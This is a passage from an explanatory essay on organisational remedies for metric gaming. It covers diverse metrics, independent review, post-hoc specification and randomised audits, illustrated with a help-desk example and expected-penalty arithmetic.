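Most of these remedies require someone to choose a measure, protect it or overrule it. Thomas and Uminsky propose that organisations use a range of metrics, combine them with qualitative accounts, and involve the people the metrics affect from the beginning. They quote the data scientist Chris Wiggins, who argues that designers can't know in advance what to measure because they can't foresee everything users will experience. At the help desk, a few conversations with customers would reveal the problem with the manual long before anyone designed a metric for it.

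Consultation does little if the people who notice a problem can't act on it. OpenAI, for example, launched its GPT-4o update despite some expert testers' misgivings. The people consulted also have their own interests. Agents may prefer measures that are easy to meet, and publishers who complained about Facebook's ranking wanted their traffic back.

Thomas and Uminsky also discuss Tom Slee's argument that algorithms need outside rules to limit gaming, but that their owners have an incentive to write rules that suit their own business. Slee suggests that journalists without Facebook's financial incentives would be better placed to handle the ethical problems of its news feed. Independent reviewers solve this conflict only if they can see the data and don't depend on the company for their income.

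In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, David Manheim separates finding a measure closer to the goal from stopping people exploiting the gap that remains. For the second problem, he discusses secrecy, randomisation, diversification and post-hoc specification, which means waiting until the work is done to decide exactly how to measure performance. The help desk could announce that it will reward solving customers' problems, then choose at the end of the quarter which records to examine. Agents would find it hard to game a measure they didn't know, but they would have to trust managers not to pick one that favoured the managers' own friends.

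There is less evidence for these governance proposals than for the Kenyan method. Thomas and Uminsky call their framework evidence-based, but they mostly show that metrics fail and offer less evidence that their remedies work.

### Do people game the remedies too?

One objection to adding metrics is that people will game the new ones too. In Indonesia, adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey, apparently to look poorer, according to a study that Björkegren and colleagues cite. A company that adds another metric every time people game an existing one may end up with many corrupted metrics instead of one.

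A measure that can be gamed can still work if gaming it is less attractive than doing the work. If a false closure takes one minute and a real fix takes 30, a check that makes the false closure take five minutes will achieve little, but one that makes it take 40 removes most of the reason to cheat. The Kenyan robust rule follows similar logic by giving more weight to behaviours that are harder to change.

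A second objection is that audits become targets too. An audit must have consequences to be useful, but people will try to influence any audit that does. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study of fish vendors in Chile, where stricter enforcement of a ban on selling an endangered fish could help vendors learn how the enforcement worked and evade it better.

One way to protect an audit from interference is to use it to decide whether to keep a measure, rather than to set individuals' pay. If the audit's phone calls show that a support desk solves far fewer problems than it reports, the company can change its training label or drop its target without penalising any agent. Agents then have little reason to interfere with the calls. The head of support still does, so someone outside the department should run them.

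An audit with penalties can also work if people can't predict which cases it will cover. Suppose a false closure adds $2 to an agent's bonus, and the company checks a random 2% of closed tickets. A $150 penalty makes the expected loss $3, so cheating no longer pays, even though agents know about the audit. The penalty has to be large because checks are rare, and an honest agent could lose $150 if a customer misremembers the conversation. Checking 20% of tickets would allow a $15 penalty with the same expected loss, but the company would have to check ten times as many tickets.
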